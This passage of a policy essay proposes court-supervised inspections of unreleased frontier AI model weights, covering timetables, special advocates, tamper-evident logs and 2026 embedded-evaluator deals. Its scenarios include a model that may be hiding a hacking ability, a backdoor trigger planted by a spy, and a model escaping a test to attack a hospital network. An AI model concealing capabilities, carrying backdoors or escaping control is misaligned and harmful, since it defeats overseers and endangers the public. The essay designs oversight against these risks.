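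These rules would affect an authorising board differently from a watchdog. When the President empties a watchdog, the agencies it watches carry on unsupervised, whereas emptying a board that must approve every inspection of weights would stop the inspections. A President who wanted access would have to keep enough seats filled, and the Senate could refuse nominees it thought too compliant. But a quarrel over appointments could also leave the government unable to examine a dangerous model, so Congress would need an exception for emergencies. A President who disliked the board would have a strong incentive to use that exception often.

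The private, industry-funded body Hassabis proposed might protect reviewers from dismissal by the President, since they would not be government officials. But a federal agency would supervise the body, and the President would control that agency.

Federal judges are much harder to remove, because they hold office for life and only Congress can dismiss them, by impeachment. The FISA court was one-sided and poorly informed, but no President could fire its judges for refusing an application. That protection is worth keeping, and Congress could keep it without creating another secret court by sending contested inspections to a small group of ordinary federal judges.

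An agency would still be the better choice for the technical work. Engineers at CAISI or a national laboratory could write the tests, propose the inspection and carry it out, while the judge decided whether the developer had to allow it. The judge would need engineers too, and the court should hire them itself, as the FISA court does its legal advisors. The Court in *Slaughter* did not explicitly decide whether the President could remove lesser officers whom a court had appointed, so the safest hires would be employees who only advised the judge and gave no orders.

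## What procedure would guard against the abuses, and what would it cost?

A small group of federal judges could decide contested inspections and government engineers could carry them out, but nobody has written the rules for either group. The illustrative case below uses an imaginary developer, model and timetable, and assumes that Congress has passed a law setting up the procedure.

### Fourteen days with an unreleased model

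A developer plans to give its newest model to trusted partners in five weeks. A federal testing agency has already tested a helpful-only version through the company's interface. That version solved 9 of 40 hacking exercises, while the company's previous model solved 22. The company attributes the drop to removing hacking material from the training data. The agency suspects that training has only hidden the ability, so it asks for a copy of the weights for 14 days.

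On day 0 an official files a sworn application. It names the model, the rule the agency used to choose it, the tests, the people who would run them and anything they would take away. The official must also swear to facts that weaken the request. In this case, the developer has offered more time for questioning, and another office in the agency would like to use the model for its own work. An oath doesn't guarantee candour, as the Carter Page applications showed. But the developer gets the application the same day, without its classified passages, and would notice if the official had left out the offer.

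The developer must record a fingerprint of the weights, send it to the court and leave the file unchanged. On day 1 the judge appoints a special advocate, who can read the classified passages and speaks for the model's users and the public. These two groups' interests can conflict, because users want the agency kept away from their conversations, while the public may need a deeper test than the agency or the developer has proposed. The law could require the advocate always to protect the conversations, but let the advocate argue for more or less testing.

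The developer and the advocate answer in writing by day 5. Both attend a closed hearing on day 6, though the developer's lawyers leave the room when the judge discusses classified evidence. The judge rules on day 7.

The judge must first decide whether more questioning would be enough. The agency cites experiments in which retraining restored knowledge that prompts could not reach. The developer replies that unusual ways of questioning a model can also work well, and that the agency hasn't tried them. The judge finds this a good reply and tells the agency to try them before the inspection starts, and to cancel the inspection if they settle the matter. But the judge also finds, with advice from the court's own engineer, that questioning alone probably won't show whether the missing ability is gone or hidden.

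The advocate then raises an argument that neither side has mentioned. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. The judge adds one earlier saved version of the model to the order.

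The judge must also choose the least intrusive access that would answer the question. The agency wants the copy on its own classified network, because it doesn't want the developer to see its tests. The judge refuses, since inspectors can take the tests to the developer's building instead. They will bring them on a sealed computer to a locked room there and retrain a copy of the model in that room. The developer's staff may not enter the room, and inspectors may not carry storage devices out.

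Both sides need to trust the record of what happens in the room. The machines keep a log in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry would make every later one fail to match. Each evening the latest fingerprint goes to the court and the developer. The developer can see when each job ran and how much computing power it used, but only the court's engineer can open the sealed contents. Jobs could be left out of the log, so the engineer also compares it with the machines' own usage meters. If the log accounts for 9,000 hours of processor time and the meters show 11,000, the inspectors have to explain the other 2,000.

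The judge's order bans every use except the listed tests. Inspectors may not search the model for personal details, read users' conversations or run the model for another office. During the tests, the model may also find real flaws in widely used software, and an agency that spies on foreign networks would have a reason to keep them secret. The judge therefore requires the inspectors to report such flaws to the clearinghouse that the June 2026 executive order, as printed in the Federal Register, already calls for to confirm them and coordinate repairs.

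Either side has until day 9 to appeal. The inspection cannot start before then, because winning an appeal afterward could not undo what inspectors had learned. The appeals court has seven days to decide.

After the inspection, the court can check that the copy was encrypted from the start, that the only key was in a device in the room, and that the inspectors destroyed the device and the drives while the court's engineer watched. Nobody can prove that no copy exists anywhere. Retrained versions count as copies. The inspectors keep a written report and the few transcripts that the judge allows.

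| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Agency files the sworn application; developer gets notice and records the fingerprint |
| 1 | Judge appoints the special advocate |
| 5 | Developer and advocate answer in writing |
| 6 | Closed hearing |
| 7 | Ruling |
| 9 | Deadline for an appeal |
| 10–23 | Inspection |
| 24–26 | Destruction of copies and check of the logs |
| 90 | Public summary |

The whole procedure takes 26 days, which is within the 30 days of access that the executive order allows, and the agency can keep querying the model during the first ten. An appeal would extend the procedure to day 33, still before the planned release but past the order's limit. If the agency wanted all 30 days for testing, the procedure would last until day 42 without an appeal.

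The judge writes a publication date for the public summary into the order. The court publishes the summary on that date unless a judge signs an extension with reasons. This prevents an official from delaying publication by doing nothing, as happened with the FISA court's opinion of March 2026. The summary names the developer and the level of access, gives the result in general terms, and lists what the inspectors could not test. Fourteen days is a short time, and without that list a clean result could reassure people more than it should.

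### Outsiders already at work inside developers

Private evaluators began working inside two frontier developers in 2026, which gives some evidence on whether inspectors could do their work without taking the weights away. In late September, six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "police yourselves". Two weeks later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that staff of METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, had received access much like an employee's. Six of them got company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*).

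METR's first project there was to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews with employees and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It was willing to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

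METR's project suggests that outsiders can do serious work on a developer's premises when the developer wants them there, but it is weaker evidence about what they could do if the developer were hostile. It also suggests that 14 days is tight. The project took about 27 person-weeks, while six inspectors would have 12 person-weeks in that time. The inspectors would have a narrower question, but someone may have hidden what they are looking for.

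OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. In November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, and the research groups Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff beforehand and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can also take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

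Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. She said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that interviews matter because "they tell you what you're missing." OpenAI told NPR that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, who could ask to speak to more people.

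Under a court order, a judge, not the company, would settle these disputes. The inspectors in the invented case would want to ask the engineers which hacking material they had removed, and a judge could order those interviews. The developer could object to an inspector who owned shares in a competitor, but unlike a company that invites evaluators, it could not choose its inspectors.

Redaction has been the harder problem. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions under the new arrangement, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could at least disclose the redactions and describe much of what was missing. An earlier agreement gave Anthropic more formal power, including a veto over publication, yet the company redacted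 nothing from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). That review was based only on the company's own risk report, so it probably had fewer secrets to reveal.

More access therefore seems to bring more redaction, and somebody neutral should decide what is redacted. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI has a sensible rule for this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A judge could apply the same rule to both the agency's and the developer's redactions.

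Transluce's agreement also bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unreleased models a government inspected would usually be of this kind. If the summary had to wait for the model's release, a developer could keep the result secret indefinitely by never releasing the model, so the court should publish the summary on the fixed date whether or not the model has been released.

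### An escaped model and a suspected spy

The ten days before the inspection would be far too long if the model had broken out of a test and was attacking a hospital network. In that case, the head of the agency signs a declaration, phones the duty judge and sends inspectors to the developer at once. The inspectors may do what is necessary to stop the attack and find out how the model escaped, but they may not take away a copy of the model. The agency files its full application by day 3, the judge hears both sides on day 5, and the emergency power ends on day 7 unless the judge has approved the inspection.

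FISA allows seven days for the application alone, but somebody can copy a set of weights in an afternoon. If the judge refuses, the court seals the results, except for anything the hospital needs to repair its systems. FISA similarly restricts the use of information that officials collect in an emergency if a judge later refuses to approve the collection.

Officials may be tempted to declare emergencies whenever the ordinary procedure is inconvenient, so the application should state when the agency first learned of the danger and what it did next. If an agency had been planning the inspection for three weeks, the developer would probably know and could tell the judge. The court should also publish how many emergencies each agency declares.

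In the second variant, the FBI has evidence that one of the developer's engineers works for a foreign government and has planted a hidden trigger in the model. The judge hears the application in secret, and the special advocate attends and opposes it where necessary. The agency must show probable cause to suspect that particular engineer. The developer's general counsel learns of the case under a nondisclosure order and quietly preserves the weights and training records, while the FBI uses a separate warrant to search the engineer's accounts. Nobody may retrain the model or copy it for the agency during this stage.

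On day 5, inspectors arrive openly and the developer's lawyers receive the application. The ordinary timetable starts then, so the case ends on about day 31. An agency could invent or exaggerate a suspicion to avoid facing an opponent for those five days, but it would gain little because it could only preserve evidence in that time. The developer could also ask the judge to punish the official who swore to the suspicion.

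### The five causes of the 1970s abuses

The lack of outside authorisation is the easiest of the five causes to address, because the agency cannot start without the judge's ruling. An agency could get around this by calling an inspection something else, such as joint research or help with the developer's security. To expose that, each developer could report every quarter how many times any government body had worked with its weights for any reason, and the court would publish the number of inspections it had approved. If a developer reported seven occasions and the court had approved only four inspections, the difference would prompt questions about the other three.

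To guard against vague standards, the sworn application must list specific tests, and the judge must explain in writing why questioning would not be enough. But the list can grow with each case, without any single ruling looking like a large step. "Cyber ability" might come to include writing convincing fraudulent emails, then convincing emails of any kind, until the agency was measuring a model's skill at political persuasion. The advocate should therefore be able to read all earlier orders and show the judge how the list has grown. The court should also publish its interpretations of the law, even when it keeps the facts secret.

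Requirements for on-site work, logs and destruction limit what the government can keep or share, so the agency has no file to consult years later. The most likely way around them is to collect the model's answers. Engineers can train one model to imitate another using large numbers of the other's answers, a method called distillation, so an agency that left with millions of transcripts would have something like a partial copy. The log would reveal this, because testing for hacking ability takes thousands of answers, not millions. Inspectors also remember what they saw, and no log can record that. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) explains that the organization limits this risk by telling only the researchers directly involved about an unreleased model and having them use a codename for it.

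Political misuse is harder to prevent, even though the application must give the rule by which the agency chose the model and the order bans other uses. An official could write a rule that fit only one company, or leak an embarrassing result about a developer that the President disliked. The dated summaries would eventually reveal a pattern of selection. If one of five similar developers had received 12 of the 20 deepest inspections, reporters and members of Congress could ask why. With so few developers, though, it might take years to tell bias from chance. A single leak would not form a pattern, so the short list of people who knew the result would help investigators more than the summaries would.

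The remaining cause, private companies' willingness to cooperate, could let the agency avoid every step of the procedure.

### A developer that says yes

In the hypothetical case, the agency could have skipped the application and called the developer's chief executive. If the company had agreed to send the weights, no judge would have seen the request. There would have been no advocate, log or published summary, and the agency could have kept the copy for as long as the company didn't object. SHAMROCK worked this way, and today's testing agreements also rest on the developer's consent alone.

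The developer's consent doesn't protect other people the copy could harm, such as those whose messages an agency might use it to read. Congress addressed a similar problem in the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Because a company can't consent for its customers, the Act generally forbids email and telephone companies to volunteer their customers' messages or records to the government. It makes exceptions for emergencies and for customers who agree.

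The act's ban also has a gap, because it does not cover data brokers, and agencies have bought people's location records from them without a warrant. A ban for model weights would work better if it applied to the agency as well as the developer. No agency, and nobody acting for one, could then hold or run the weights of an unreleased frontier model without a court order, whether the weights came from the developer or from someone else, such as a data centre owner, a contractor or a friendly evaluator.

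A ban on all access, however, would do a lot of harm. Developers might stop volunteering for CAISI's tests if each one meant a court case. The government also needs to buy AI models like any other customer, sometimes for classified networks. A workable law would let the government question a model without an order, even with the safeguards off, because the developer runs the model and can end the session. It would require an order when the weights leave the developer's control or when inspectors retrain them. For a released model installed on a government network under an ordinary contract, registration with the court might be enough, along with a rule against altering the model or using it for anything outside the contract.

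Willing developers could have a quicker procedure. The agency and the company would file their agreement jointly, and the special advocate would have three days to object. If the advocate did not object, the judge would approve the agreement without a hearing. Judges already review some agreements between the government and a company. Under the Tunney Act of 1974, the Justice Department must publish its proposed settlement of a civil antitrust case, and a judge must find that the settlement is in the public interest before approving it. Congress passed the act after a suspiciously lenient settlement with ITT, which had also been one of the SHAMROCK companies.

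Judges have nearly always approved settlements under the Tunney Act, and the same could happen here. When one refused to approve a settlement with Microsoft in 1995, an appeals court reversed the decision. Judges have little basis for refusing what both sides want if they hear from nobody else with access to the facts. The special advocate is meant to provide that missing opposition, and would need help from the court's engineers and the power to demand documents. An advocate who loses probably cannot appeal, for the same constitutional reason that applies to the FISA court's amici.

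Even a clear ban needs somebody to enforce it. FISA already made warrantless wiretapping a crime when telephone companies began helping the NSA do it after September 11, 2001. The companies had written assurances that the President had authorised the programme. After the New York Times exposed it in 2005, customers filed dozens of lawsuits, and in 2008 Congress gave the companies immunity. A developer that received similar assurances today could reasonably expect similar protection.

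Several measures would make a secret handover riskier. A senior security officer at each developer could certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that no government body held its weights without an order. The law could state that an official's assurance is no defence, and set damages in advance so that users would not have to prove their losses from a secret copy. Employees are the most likely to expose a breach, since moving two terabytes of closely guarded weights would normally involve several engineers. Mitch and colleagues include whistleblower protection in the strictest of their schemes for securing frontier AI. Rewarding whistleblowers, as in cases of fraud against the government, would probably help more.

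An inspector general could also search the agency's computers for models the court had never approved. None of this would stop a later Congress from granting immunity again, but the companies would have to ask for it publicly, as the telephone companies did in 2008, and by then people would know about the handover.

### Delay, secrecy and engineers

The procedure's delay is modest for an ordinary inspection and could be almost nothing if the agency applied during training. Delay would hurt the developer more when a model was ready to sell and a competitor was about to release its own. The developer can shorten the delay by not contesting the application, so the agency can use the threat of delay to put pressure on it. Judges should therefore keep to the timetable even when the government asks for more time. A faster process does not necessarily keep products available, since Anthropic's customers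 lost Fable 5 in June without any hearing.

Secrecy gets harder to keep as more people take part. The invented case adds a judge, a clerk, two court engineers, an advocate and several lawyers to the six inspectors. Most of them would never touch the weights, but each could reveal that the model existed or what it could do. Some outsiders also improve security. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several unknown weaknesses. An on-site inspection should start with a similar check of the room and its machines, because the room could otherwise become the easiest place to steal the model from.

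Hiring enough engineers may be the largest cost. If ten developers each released a model every month, and every model needed a full inspection by six inspectors for two weeks, the work would require about 31 full-time inspectors. The court would also need five engineers of its own if they spent two working weeks on each case. That is a small staff for a government, but these engineers can earn far more elsewhere. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four outside evaluators, for more than $5 billion. A fair screening rule would also reduce the workload, since most models would need only questioning. If one in five needed its weights inspected, six or seven inspectors would be enough.

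The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the government's assessments of frontier models. The centres would make good inspectors because they already have secure buildings and technical staff, and limits on their outside work keep them from depending on developers' money. But they would be a poor source of engineers for the court, because the centres the Federation names depend on work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The court should pay its own engineers and keep them for several years at a time, with a ban on moving straight to a developer or an agency that appears before it.
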